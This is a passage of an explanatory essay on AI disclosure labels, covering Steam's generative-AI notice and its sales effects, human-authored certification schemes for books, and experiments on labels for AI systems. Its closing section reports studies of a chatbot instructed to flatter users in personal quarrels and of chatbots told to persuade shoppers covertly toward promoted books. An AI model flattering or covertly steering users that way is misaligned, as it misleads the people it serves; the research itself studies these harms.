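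A safer chatbot's advantage hardly shows in use. As with the unseen game, its developer can't count on users' experience to offset whatever they associate with the word "AI".

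## What AI disclosure did to games sold on Steam

The bidders in the game auction had played each game first, but Steam shoppers usually decide from a trailer, screenshots, the price and other players' reviews, so a label has more room to influence them. Since January 2024, Valve, which runs Steam, has required developers to tell shoppers about their use of generative AI. About 69,000 games have come out under the rule, and about 19,000 of them carry a disclosure.

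### What developers must declare

Before Valve approves a game, the developer fills in a questionnaire about its contents. Valve's guide to the form, *Content Survey*, divides AI content into two kinds. Developers make pre-generated content, such as artwork or music, with AI tools before the game goes on sale. An AI system makes live-generated content, such as a character's improvised replies, during play. Developers who use live-generated content must also describe their safeguards against illegal output. The game's store page shows much of what the developer discloses about AI, according to GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI Content on Steam* (2024).

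Before release, Valve's staff compare developers' disclosure answers with the game and its store page, but a finished image may show no sign of AI use. After release, Valve relies largely on customer reports. 80 Level's *Steam Has Clarified Its Rules on the Use of AI* calls the rule mandatory "though lacklusterly enforced".

The original rule covered any content made "with the help of AI tools", including code, so a programmer who asked a chatbot to fix a bug arguably had to declare it. Valve narrowed the form in January 2026, and developers now declare pre-generated content only if it appears in marketing or "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", as PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* reported. Valve added that "efficiency gains" from AI tools are not the focus, according to GamingOnLinux (2026). A label on a 2025 game might therefore mean only that AI wrote some code,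 while a label on a later game should mean that players can see or hear AI-generated content.

The label covers games that use AI in very different ways. A Reddit user sorted the disclosures by purpose, and 松本 (2026) reported the results in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*. About 63% of the disclosures mentioned art and 30% mentioned text or translation. Only 3% involved AI that generates content during play, and 8% of the games used AI just for the store page. Developers must describe their use of AI, but many write a single vague line.

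### How common the label has become

Developers disclosed AI in 2,215 of the 18,409 games released in 2024, or 12%, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*. The share was 22% in 2025 and 42% in 2026 up to the start of December. In the Reddit user's monthly count, it rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 49.9% in October 2026. This was faster than the pseudonymous analyst fragwyz had projected in *Three years of AI on Steam*. Extrapolating from data up to July 2026, fragwyz expected labelled games to pass half of new releases in 2027 or 2028.

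If the share keeps climbing, each label will tell shoppers less, and the games without one will stand out instead.

### Sales and ratings of labelled games

Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, called the disclosure a "Scarlet Letter" that makes it much harder for a game to succeed (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). Epic owns a rival store, so Sweeney has an interest in the matter, but the sales data look bad for labelled games.

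Valve doesn't publish sales, so researchers count reviews, which tend to rise with sales. In *AI in Games*, Burton (2025), who works for the market-data firm Game Oracle, counted the reviews that paid games received in their first month, when most sales happen. The sample covered 9,879 games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% disclosed AI. After controlling for publisher, developer experience and game type, Burton found that games with a disclosure got about 53% fewer reviews, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*. The gap was largest for established studios, at 40% to 60%, as Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals* reported, and there was none for low-quality games.

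Fragwyz's census covered all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. Labelled games were about 55% as likely as unlabelled games from the same month to reach 100 reviews, which corresponds very roughly to 3,000 sales. That ratio hadn't improved in two years, though AI tools had become much better and labels much more familiar. The census result is close to Burton's estimate but doesn't independently confirm it, because the census includes the games Burton studied.

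Labelled and unlabelled games differ much less in ratings than in sales. The table does not adjust for other differences between them. The last row comes from *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, in which Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) searched negative reviews for words that critics of AI often use.

| Measure | Labelled | Not labelled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
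| Games with no reviews | Nearly 20% | 15% | Tech4Gamers, from Burton's data |
| Typical number of first-month reviews | 4 | 7 | Tech4Gamers, from Burton's data |
| Typical rating, games with at least 100 reviews | 84.6% | 88.3% | Tech4Gamers, from Burton's data |
| Average rating, 2026 games with at least 50 reviews | 77% | 83% | 松本 |
| AI-related words in negative reviews | 22.3% | 17.2% | Wiesinger and colleagues |

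The gap in the last row is 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 13, so the true difference could be zero. Only 19 unlabelled games had enough negative reviews to count. The list of words also included "lazy" and "soulless", which players have long used about games made without AI.

Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, found that players rated games that disclosed AI use about as well as Steam games in general, with a median of 85.9% positive reviews. Madanamootoo co-founded a company that sells AI tools for planning games. The result is still consistent with the others, because a gap of four to six points is easy to miss in a small sample.

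Good ratings don't rule out a large sales penalty, because people who refuse to buy AI games don't review them. But if buyers like labelled games almost as much as other games, disappointment with the games probably doesn't explain why labelled games sell half as well, at least among games that found an audience. The cause is more likely to be something that affects people before they buy, such as the label, an unattractive store page or a smaller advertising budget.

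### What else could explain the gap

Burton set out to measure how a developer's use of AI affects a game's reviews. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't isolate the label's effect, because using AI can change the game itself as well as what shoppers think of it.

Burton could control for a studio's experience but not for the time and money it spent on a particular game, so the label may not have caused the whole gap in reviews. Suppose the label has no effect, and carefully made games average 100 reviews while hasty ones average 20. If 80% of labelled games and 30% of unlabelled games are hasty, labelled games average 36 reviews and unlabelled games average 76. Labelled games then get 53% fewer reviews, which is the gap Burton found. These numbers are invented, and a smaller difference in care would explain only part of the gap.

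Burton tried to work out how strong a hidden factor of this kind would have to be. According to PC Gamer, it would need to nearly triple the odds that a developer uses AI and cut reviews by 22%. That threshold looks too low, because a factor that cuts reviews by 22% can't produce a larger gap than that, even if every labelled game had it and no unlabelled game did. To explain the whole gap, the factor would have to cut reviews by more than half. But a factor that strong is easy to imagine on Steam, where fragwyz estimates that the top 1% of games earn about 94% of the revenue and 28% of games get no reviews.

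Labelled games also seem to differ in budget. Fragwyz compared the disclosures of 138 labelled games that had at least 1,000 reviews and 400 that had fewer than 50. The unsuccessful games were more likely to mention AI art (72% against 57%). The successful ones were three times as likely to mention AI voices or translation, which a developer needs only for a game with a script and foreign customers.

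Burton took the larger penalty for established studios as evidence of stigma, reasoning that the label hurts games that would otherwise have done well. That may be right, since well-known studios have fans and journalists who read the disclosures. But an experienced studio that turns to AI art may be short of money, and a penalty would be hard to detect in a game that was only going to get two reviews.

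The Reddit count fits the same pattern. Among 2026 games with at least 1,000 reviews, 14% disclosed AI, compared with 47% of games with fewer than 10. Since about 40% of games overall disclosed AI, labelled games reached 1,000 reviews at roughly a quarter of the rate of the others. Timing explains some of this gap, because labels are most common on the newest games, which have had the least time to collect reviews. Some labelled games have still succeeded, including Crimson Desert, Arc Raiders and NBA 2K27.

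*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) analysed 508,192 reviews and found that players recommended games with an AI disclosure less often than games tagged "procedural generation", in which conventional algorithms build levels or landscapes. A closer reading of 600 reviews showed that players took generative AI as a sign that the developer had invested little in the game. If developers who use AI do invest less on average, the penalty for disclosing AI is not all stigma.

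The comparison with procedural generation is also imperfect, because players apply that tag themselves, often to games they value for endless variety. Reviewers had typically played those games for 370 minutes, compared with 148 for the AI games. Bazzaz and Cooper note that players also called procedural generation "soulless" after the space game No Man's Sky disappointed them in 2016, but came to accept the technique as the developers improved the game. Players may take longer to accept AI than the two years that fragwyz's data covers.

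### Games that don't declare AI

Burton assumed that developers declare AI use truthfully because defying Steam, which provides most of their income, would be riskier than disclosing. But if a label halved a game's sales, as Burton found, developers would have a strong reason to hide their AI use, and successful studios would have the strongest because they have the most to lose.

Fragwyz used archived copies of store pages to find when each label first appeared. Among labelled games with significant revenue, 22% had added the label after release, in one case 20 months later. Many of these additions came around January 2026, when Valve rewrote its disclosure form. The clustering suggests that many developers were complying late, though some may have added AI content in an update. It is not known how many developers should have disclosed AI use but never did.

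An industry survey that Madanamootoo and Alla cite found that 36% of game professionals use AI tools. If five of them made a game and each had an independent 36% chance of using AI, the chance that at least one used it would be 89%. Much of that use would be behind the scenes, and such use has been exempt from disclosure since 2026. But many games released in 2025 could have used AI without declaring it, since only 22% of new games that year had a label.

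Undeclared AI use also distorts the sales comparison. Suppose 1,000 games come out. The 700 made without AI average 80 reviews. Of the 300 made with AI, 200 declare it and average 40 reviews, while 100 don't declare it, to protect their better sales, and average 100. Labelled games then get 52% fewer reviews than unlabelled ones, but games made with AI get only 25% fewer than games made without it. If mostly the weakest games failed to declare AI use, the comparison would instead understate the gap.

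Players do some of the policing that Valve doesn't. AI Check 2, a volunteer group on Steam, marks a game as "Not-Recommended" if its developer hides AI use or describes it inaccurately, and as "Informational" if the developer discloses it properly. This gives developers a reason to be honest. A second group, Does This Game Use GenAI? (2025), looks for games with undeclared AI. Its founder complains that Steam puts the notice at the end of the page, where buyers can easily miss it. Steam has no filter for hiding labelled games, so a programmer released a browser extension in February 2026 that makes the notice easier to see. Volunteers who judge by eye will accuse some innocent artists, because people are poor at telling AI pictures from human ones.

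Developers who disclose AI use don't always benefit. Crystal Dynamics angered players by disclosing AI use in its Tomb Raider remake, though it described the finished content as "human-crafted". Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* points out that if that description is accurate, the narrowed rule didn't require a disclosure. Frontier Developments removed generative AI from Jurassic World Evolution 3 after a long dispute, according to ScreenHub's *Steam’s Generative AI disclosure use is reportedly up 800% in 2025*. Food makers made a similar change when they replaced beet sugar to avoid a GMO label.

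### An experiment that would isolate the label

Valve could measure the effect of the AI notice by showing it to a random half of the visitors to a game's store page. Both halves would see the same game, price, trailer and reviews, so any difference in purchases would come from the notice. If 2% of visitors normally buy, about 75,000 visitors in each half would be enough to detect a fall to 1.8%, and Valve could pool many games to reach that number. About 2,000 in each half would be enough to detect a fall as large as Burton's 53%.

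Valve might not want to hide a disclosure that it requires. It could instead show everyone the notice, but put it beside the price for half of shoppers and leave it at the bottom of the page for the rest. That would measure the effect of making the label easier to notice, which a regulator choosing a design would want to know. Neither experiment would measure the harm from angry reviews and press coverage, which reach both groups.

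Outsiders can estimate part of a label's effect without Valve's help. They could take games that gained a label around January 2026 and compare the change in their rate of new reviews with the change for unlabelled games of the same age. The rewritten disclosure form prompted many of these labels, so their timing depended less on how each game was selling. But most sales happen soon after launch, so this method would mainly show how a label affects a game that has already sold most of its copies.

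## How AI-free certification works and who would gain from it

Steam shoppers who want a game made without AI can only check that it has no AI notice, which is an unreliable sign. Book buyers have even less information. Amazon asks authors whether they used AI but won't publish the answers, according to a letter from Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, in Friedman's *My concerns about the Authors Guild Human Authored certification*. Some authors and publishers have therefore begun to label their own books as human-made.

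In March 2026 the BBC counted at least eight initiatives offering AI-free labels, according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On*. Some publishers label books themselves, without an outside certifier. Faber and Faber stamps certain books "Human Written", and the German publisher Loewe introduced its own "Without AI" label in February, as Pape (2026) reported in *Made by humans*. The schemes define "human-made" differently, and several never examine the work they label.

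### Promises and checks

The Authors Guild launched its Human Authored mark for members in January 2025 and opened it to other authors in March 2026. An author proves their identity, signs a licence agreement promising that people wrote the text, and receives a registration number that readers can look up. The Guild doesn't examine the book, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text, according to its *Human Authored FAQ*. It relies on the law instead. An author who lies breaches the contract, infringes the Guild's trademark and may be committing consumer fraud.

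The Society of Authors in Britain and the Writers' Union of Canada run schemes under the same name. The Canadian one opened in November 2026 and accepts only single-author books published since 2020. Members make a legal declaration about their own work, and the union will not advise on whether a particular book qualifies (Writers' Union of Canada, *Frequently Asked Questions*). John Degen, the union's head, calls his own declaration "a promise" and not proof (Degen, 2026, *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*).

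Other certifiers look for evidence. Books By People, a British company, reviews a manuscript's history and the accounts the author used to write it. Verify My Writing runs the text through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and offers a seal to anything that scores at least 95 out of 100 for human writing. BriefGlance's *Human-Certified* describes a certifier that confirms the author's identity, requires a pledge and a legal declaration, runs more than one detector, and checks e-books again later in case the author has added AI text.

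Proudly Human certifies work in several industries. In April 2026 it approved everything made by Manager Tools, a management-training company, including its podcasts. The certifier likens its mark to organic and fair-trade labels, but when announcing the approval, Proudly Human (2026) didn't explain how it checks the work or how much AI it allows, and buyers would need to know both.

Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, checks its own articles and images before publishing them. Its software, MadeByHumans, runs several detectors, and if they raise a warning, an editor has to review the material before overriding it. Press Gazette believes it is the first news outlet that anyone has independently verified as human-made. "Independently" is generous, since Press Gazette owns half of the venture that makes the software. The venture hasn't published error rates or described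 an outside audit, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet*. (An AI system drafted that article and Abu-Fadel edited it, as a note at the end discloses.)

| Scheme | What it covers | Check | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Text of books published in the US | Identity only | Free for members, \$10 a title for others |
| Writers' Union of Canada | Text of members' books | Signed declaration | Open only to members |
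| Proudly Human | Books, podcasts, training, journalism | Its own certification process | Not in its announcement |
| Books By People | Books from member publishers | Drafts, accounts, analysis of the text | Depends on the publisher's turnover and number of titles |
| Press Gazette | Articles and images | Several detectors, then an editor | Other newsrooms pay by use |

Penalties vary as much as checks do. The Guild can sue, while the small certifier HC Mark revokes a certificate and keeps the fee if the holder lied. HC Mark's terms also forbid holders from presenting the certificate as a guarantee of human authorship, which is honest but leaves buyers unsure what the certificate means.

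### Where each scheme draws the line

Almost everyone who writes on a computer uses some AI, if only to catch spelling mistakes, so a certifier has to decide which uses to allow. The Guild and the Canadian union agree about using AI for spelling and research but disagree about using it to plan a book.

| Use of AI | Authors Guild | Writers' Union of Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | Allowed, for small corrections | Allowed |
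| Research | Allowed | Allowed |
| Outlining | Allowed only "at a very high level" | Allowed |
| Rewriting whole sentences | Not allowed | Not allowed if it generates text |
| Index | Allowed | No specific rule |
| Cover art | Not allowed | Outside the declaration, which covers only text |

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to invent the characters and plot of a thriller, then writes every sentence alone. The book seems to qualify for a label in Canada. Under the US Authors Guild's FAQ, it falls outside the spirit of the mark, although the Guild accepted outlining without reservation when it opened the scheme to non-members. If a second novelist invents the whole story alone but has a chatbot rewrite the clumsy paragraphs, that book fails in both countries. Only the first book could carry a label, though a reader who cares mainly about human imagination might well prefer the second.

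The rules also don't address some common objections to AI. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* certifies works as written "without the use of generative artificial intelligence", but allows authors to use it for research and brainstorming. Someone who boycotts AI over its training data or electricity use could therefore buy a certified novel whose author used a chatbot for research every day.

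Some schemes have tried a numerical limit on AI use. The Not By AI badge allowed less than 10% AI output (Willison, 2023, *16th March 2023*). Authortegrity, which was still preparing to launch in 2023, planned to count a book as human-authored if people had created at least half of it (Writer Beware, 2023, *Dear Author, Are You Human?*). In a 90,000-word novel, the first rule would allow almost 9,000 AI-written words and the second up to 45,000. Either limit requires someone to measure how much of a text came from AI, which is harder than deciding whether any of it did.

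Both unions treat a translation as a separate work, so a Canadian translator can register one without making any claim about the original book. If a publisher used a chatbot to translate a certified Hungarian novel, the English edition could not carry the Guild's mark for its own text. Eligibility is harder to judge when a translator starts from a machine draft and reworks every line. The Guild's rule allows no more than a trivial amount of the machine's wording to remain, and the translator may not know how much does.

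Sound recordings raise the same problem without any words to compare. Jeffrey Anthony points out in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) that mastering software sold for over a decade contains processes its makers now market as AI. Similarly, one noise-reduction program filters out a constant hum, while another uses a trained model to rebuild a muffled voice, creating sound that no microphone picked up. Both may appear in a menu as "reduce noise", and a rule against "AI" might catch both, depending on how their makers advertise them.

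Anthony's own organisation, the Musical Form Institute, avoids arguing about what counts as AI by banning specific processes. Its certificate rules out generative AI, pitch correction, and software that moves notes onto an exact beat. A producer can tell whether a recording complies, but the rule also excludes a great deal of music that people made long before generative AI existed.

Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher, told the BBC that AI use is a spectrum and needs a more comprehensive system than a choice between "AI" and "AI-free". Austrian publishers reached a similar conclusion. They told the news agency APA that a blanket AI-free sticker was unworkable, and they adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). (Entangled Text sells AI writing tools. It also reports that Belgian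 publishers are considering a no-AI mark.)

A contract can cover details that a sticker can't, such as which chapters an author drafted with AI and whether the illustrator used it. The publisher can then decide what to accept. But readers learn nothing unless the publisher tells them, just as Aldi's and Lidl's customers didn't know about the chains' GM-free agreements with suppliers. Like the Guild's mark, the contract also depends on authors' honesty.

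### What a detector adds

Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry, thinks a certificate without independent verification is not meaningful. She worries less about scammers than about ordinary authors who play down their AI use. After hearing from small presses that had run their authors' manuscripts through the AI detector Pangram, she guessed that 25% to 50% of books, especially non-fiction, now contain some text that AI wrote or helped to write.

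In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 authors who apply for a certificate, 50 used AI in a way that breaks the rules. The certifier's detector catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 950, so the certifier rejects 45 rule-breakers and about 10 honest applicants, and certifies 5 rule-breakers. If the detector catches only half of the rule-breakers, 25 of them receive certificates and the certifier still rejects about 10 honest applicants.

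| | No detector | Catches 90% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers certified | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| Honest applicants rejected | 0 | About 10 | About 10 |
| Rule-breakers among certified books | 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Honest authors among those rejected | – | 17% | 28% |

Even the weaker detector helps readers, since it cuts the share of false certificates by almost half. But it harms the honest authors it rejects, who make up a larger share of rejections as the detector gets worse at catching cheats. A certifier that publishes its rejections would be accusing some honest authors of lying, so an appeals process matters. Authors who appeal would need evidence such as dated drafts, which not everyone keeps.

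The result also depends on how many applicants used AI. If 300 of the 1,000 had, which is closer to Friedman's guess, the better detector would let through 30, or about 4% of the certified books. The weaker one would let through 150, or 18%. The same company's certificate, using the same software, would then be far less reliable for non-fiction than for a kind of book in which few authors use AI.

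The 50% figure may be realistic for authors who are trying to cheat. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) reports that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the author produced the text. An author who knows that a certifier uses Pangram can buy access to it and rewrite the suspicious passages until the book passes. Honest authors have less reason to check their books first, so being able to practice with the software helps cheats more than honest authors.

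Rasenberger argues that certification can work without a detector because contracts rely on promises backed by law. Authors already promise their publishers that a book is original, and nobody calls that an honour system. Few authors, she says, would risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a badge. Suppose an author earns \$2 a copy and a false certificate would sell 200 extra copies. The \$400 gain isn't worth it if the chance of having to pay \$200,000 is above 0.2%.

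This argument depends on proving that an author used AI, which is difficult. In a plagiarism case a judge can compare the book with the original, but a chatbot user leaves no original to compare, and the Guild itself doesn't trust detectors. It might win a case by obtaining someone's chat logs or hearing from a former assistant, but 0.2% could be optimistic for an author who works alone and keeps quiet. The same difficulty would undermine the random inspections that Bonroy and Constantatos recommend.

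Still, the promise probably does some good. Authors have to read a definition and sign it, and some who would stretch the truth in conversation won't sign a false legal declaration. The promise is somewhat more reliable than an ordinary claim in a blurb and much less reliable than a laboratory test for modified genes.

### Whether readers will pay more

*Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) reports that the UK scheme signed up more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books in its first six months. The Guild says its members had added its mark to thousands of books before it opened the scheme to non-members. Degen reports that close to 100 of the Canadian union's almost 3,000 members registered overnight. These figures are evidence of what authors want but not evidence about readers, and US members pay nothing extra to register.

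Friedman knew of no study showing that certified books had gained market value, and she found publishers in no hurry to certify. But her copy editor, who reads a lot of fiction on Amazon's subscription service, would value a reliable signal that a book was entirely human-written.

There is little evidence on what people actually pay for human-made work, and most of it is indirect. In the game auction by Conlon and Schwardmann, bidders didn't pay more for games with a human designer, though those designers had also used AI. Many more studies have measured ratings. In one that Dibia cites, 565 people rated identical paintings lower when told that AI had made them. In another, readers correctly identified AI-written poems only 46.6% of the time and rated them above human poems for rhythm and beauty. As in the picture test, many people wouldn't notice the lack of a human author unless someone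 told them.

Sales of self-published fiction support the same conclusion. Dibia describes a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran a detector over 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance and matched them to Amazon sales records. Books with a substantial amount of AI text, none of which disclosed it, sold on a commercial scale and took top positions from books without any. These sales show that human authors can't count on quality alone to keep their customers. Because readers weren't told about the AI, we can't tell whether they would have paid more for a book certified as human-written.

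A small premium can cover the cost of a certificate. At \$2 a copy, a non-member who pays the Guild \$10 needs five extra sales to recover the fee. As with organic milk, certification costs little compared with the work it certifies. A novel that took a year to write would need a far larger premium to compete with one that a machine drafted in an afternoon.

### Suspicion of books without a mark

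Friedman quotes an author who asked whether a few certified books in a bookshop would make customers think AI had written all the others. "Non-GMO" labels raised similar doubts about unlabelled wine, but not about unlabelled produce.

Readers have started to suspect that AI wrote some books, even without a certificate for comparison. In late February and early March 2026, Dibia collected 863 reviews of one to three stars from 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored each review from 1 to 10 for how strongly the reviewer suspected AI authorship, and Dibia counted scores of 5 or more as suspicion. A person who scored 50 of the reviews without seeing the model's scores disagreed with it on one.

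By this count, 38 reviews, or 4.4%, voiced suspicion. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, although that is only 13 of 37 reviews, all from three titles. It was below 6% in every other category, including gardening at 5.7% and American history at 0.8%. Two of the 38 reviews did not mention AI authorship.

Some suspicions were well founded. Reviewers of one herbal guide complained that the author didn't exist and that the photographs showed the wrong plants. Others were mistaken. One reviewer thought AI had written most of a book from 2018, and another thought a book from 2019 read like a copy of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Of the 36 reviews that alleged AI authorship, 7 gave no evidence and most of the rest pointed to things like shallow content or a familiar prose style, which suggests that "AI-generated" has partly become another way to call a book bad.

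Dibia sampled the critical reviews that other customers had found most helpful, so the 4.4% describes the criticism shoppers are likely to see, not what readers in general think. Suspected books ranked no lower than others on the bestseller lists, with a median position of 5.5 against 7. That is weak evidence that suspicion is harmless, because the sample included only bestsellers and would have missed any book that accusations had kept off the lists.

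False accusations of using AI also hurt people who aren't bestselling authors. The photographer Robert Wilson told PetaPixel that sceptics online had dismissed a real photo shoot of his as AI. Some people post detector scores to shame writers, and some writers now add typos on purpose to make their work look human, according to the Reuters Institute. A certificate might give people who are falsely accused some evidence that their work is human-made.

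Certification could also make things worse for everyone without a certificate. Dibia cites an estimate that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. Suppose 500 of 1,000 new books contain AI text, and only authors who wrote their own text apply for a certificate.

| Human-written books with a certificate | Chance that an uncertified book contains AI text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
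| 10 | 51% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 400 | 83% |

If only ten books are certified, a missing certificate means almost nothing, but if 400 are, a sensible reader would assume that an uncertified book contains AI, and the 100 honest authors who hadn't applied would suffer for it. This process, called unraveling, works as intended only if certification is cheap and open to everyone. The British and Canadian schemes both currently exclude non-members and books from before 2020, so readers who took a missing certificate seriously would have to make an exception for older books.

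### Who gains

Established authors can get a certificate easily, since the unions give it to members. They also need it less, because readers who know a novelist's earlier work have some reason to trust the next book. Fame doesn't guarantee that trust, though, and one reviewer in Dibia's sample thought that Martha Stewart's gardening handbook read like "a series of Google searches".

Self-published authors have more to gain. Their books attracted more suspicion than those from established publishers, averaging 1.80 against 1.15 on Dibia's ten-point scale, perhaps because they more often contain AI text. Honest newcomers benefit most from a mark that readers believe, because they have no reputation to rely on. But readers also have the least reason to believe their unsupported promises, so promise-based schemes help them only a little. The Guild also limits authors to ten titles a year without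 special permission, which keeps out mass producers of AI books but may inconvenience prolific romance writers.

Small companies can also gain from certification. Quibble, a reading app founded in Zurich in 2025, was the first publisher that Proudly Human certified, and the label could help it stand out against Amazon. Books By People charges publishers according to their turnover, which should make its mark affordable for small presses.

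In *IMHO writing publishing awards have difficult decisions to make regarding AI*, Friedman expects writers to pay for certification if prizes ever demand outside proof of human authorship. A voluntary label would then become compulsory for anyone who wanted a prize, and the cost would be harder on a poet who enters twenty competitions a year than on a bestselling novelist.

Certifiers have the clearest reason to want more labels, though not all of them make money. Rasenberger doesn't expect the Guild's scheme to break even. Its \$10 fee leaves about \$8 after the identity check, and she estimates that any lawsuit would cost at least six figures, so it would take fees from 12,500 titles to cover a \$100,000 case. The unions benefit in other ways. Dillon urges authors to recruit colleagues into the Society so that they can use the mark, and the Society also uses the scheme to press the government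 for compulsory labels on AI content.

Commercial certifiers have a conflict of interest. The company behind the Winston AI detector sells a badge for human-made content (Winston AI's *HUMN-1 Certification badge*), so it profits from public worry about AI whether or not the badge reassures anyone. Master Book Builders, which helps authors produce books, certifies its own clients' work. It has watched those clients write and may know more than any detector could show, but it would lose business by failing them. HC Mark refunds applicants it declines, which is fair to honest authors rejected by mistake but gives the company a financial reason to approve applications.

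## Whether a label can tell buyers which AI system is safer

Labels that show only whether a product uses AI don't help buyers compare the safety of products that do. Someone who has already decided to use a chatbot can't use them to choose a safer one, and a developer who makes a chatbot safer displays the same "AI" notice as before.

A label can help buyers choose the safer system only if the label changes when a system gets safer. A warning about a specific fault could do that, as could a grade or certificate based on a test. Researchers have tried all three on AI systems, with mixed results.

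### A market with good and bad AI systems

The most direct test is the lemons experiment by Erlei and colleagues. Each of their 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a photographed patch of skin was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents, and participants found out straight away whether the answer was right.

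Good systems gave the right answer 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. The bad systems were not very realistic, because on yes-or-no questions anyone could be right 85% of the time by reversing their answers. Each system had a test score for accuracy and a rating for the quality of its training data, and good systems did well on both. Bad systems always had poor data, but a third of them had a high accuracy score, much as a real system might do well on a standard test and badly in use.

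Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others also saw the accuracy scores. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Another 30 people, in the market with nine bad systems, saw both the accuracy score and the data rating, so they could identify the good system with certainty.

The table's second and third columns follow from the study's design, and the last shows the gain Erlei and colleagues measured. They expected people to get about 55% of the answers right without help.

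| Bad systems out of ten | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of a system picked from those with a high score | Extra right answers per ten decisions from showing the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Participants who saw the scores delegated about as often as those who didn't, but they picked better systems. The scores therefore shifted decisions from worse systems to better ones, which is what supporters of labels hope for. An "AI" notice can't do this, because at most it changes whether people use AI.

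The scores helped least in the market with the most bad systems. Nine of its ten systems were bad, including three of the four with high scores. Participants would have done better not to delegate to any system, but many kept delegating.

Full information helped much more. Participants who could identify the good system got about three more answers in ten right than those who saw only names. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time. Deciding the rest themselves cost them an average of 147 coins each, or 18% of the 810 coins they could have expected from always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI. The 57.7% figure is rough because it comes from 30 people in one kind of market. If it is close, a developer with the best system and a perfect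 label would still lose many customers, who would rely on their own less accurate judgement instead.

People who saw only accuracy scores in the market with three bad systems did about as well as people who saw everything in the market with nine bad systems. So a rule that kept most of the bad systems off sale might help users as much as a perfect label would.

Participants without scores also learned little about the AI systems by using them. They got feedback after every decision, yet they overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Real users have a harder task, because dangerous answers are rare and may not look dangerous. The experiment had no real sellers and a fixed cost of delegating, so it couldn't test whether labels lead developers to build better systems. In Chile, much of the gain from food warning labels came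 from producers changing their recipes.

### Warnings about what a chatbot does

Regulators could require labels to warn about a particular fault instead of giving a test score. One such fault is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Earlier studies found that talking to a flattering chatbot makes people less willing to make up after a quarrel, and that users prefer such chatbots to ones that disagree with them.

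Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers instructed the chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and another saw a notice that the chatbot was AI. Two more groups saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one of these warnings added that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

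The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot by up to 0.18 standard deviations, which is a small change. At the largest effect, a randomly chosen person who saw a warning would report less trust than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

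The warnings didn't reliably change the chatbot's effect on people's judgement. Warned participants were about as sure that they had been in the right as people who saw no warning, and about as willing to apologise or make amends. The margin of error allows for a small benefit, a reduction in certainty of up to 0.2 standard deviations. Warned participants also felt just as understood and cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work partly through that feeling.

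All participants had to use the same flattering chatbot, so the experiment tested whether a warning protects people who keep using a product. A warning can also help by leading people to switch products. Warned participants were slightly less likely to want to use the chatbot again, so some of them might have switched to a less flattering rival if one had been available.

In another experiment, people could easily avoid what the warning was about. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, invited 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to promote, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a promoted book about 20% of the time.

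| How people shopped | Chose a promoted book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with promoted books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed promoted books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The warning told participants in advance that the chatbot would promote certain books, and a label marked each one. The share who chose a promoted book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the drop could be chance. Given the margin of error, the warning might have reduced the share by as much as 12 points, which would still leave about half the participants choosing a promoted book.

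It is less clear that the promotion harmed participants. They could swap their book for \$1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others. When they learned the full story, only about 5% more of them took the money. People might take a "Sponsored" label more seriously on a medicine than on a novel.

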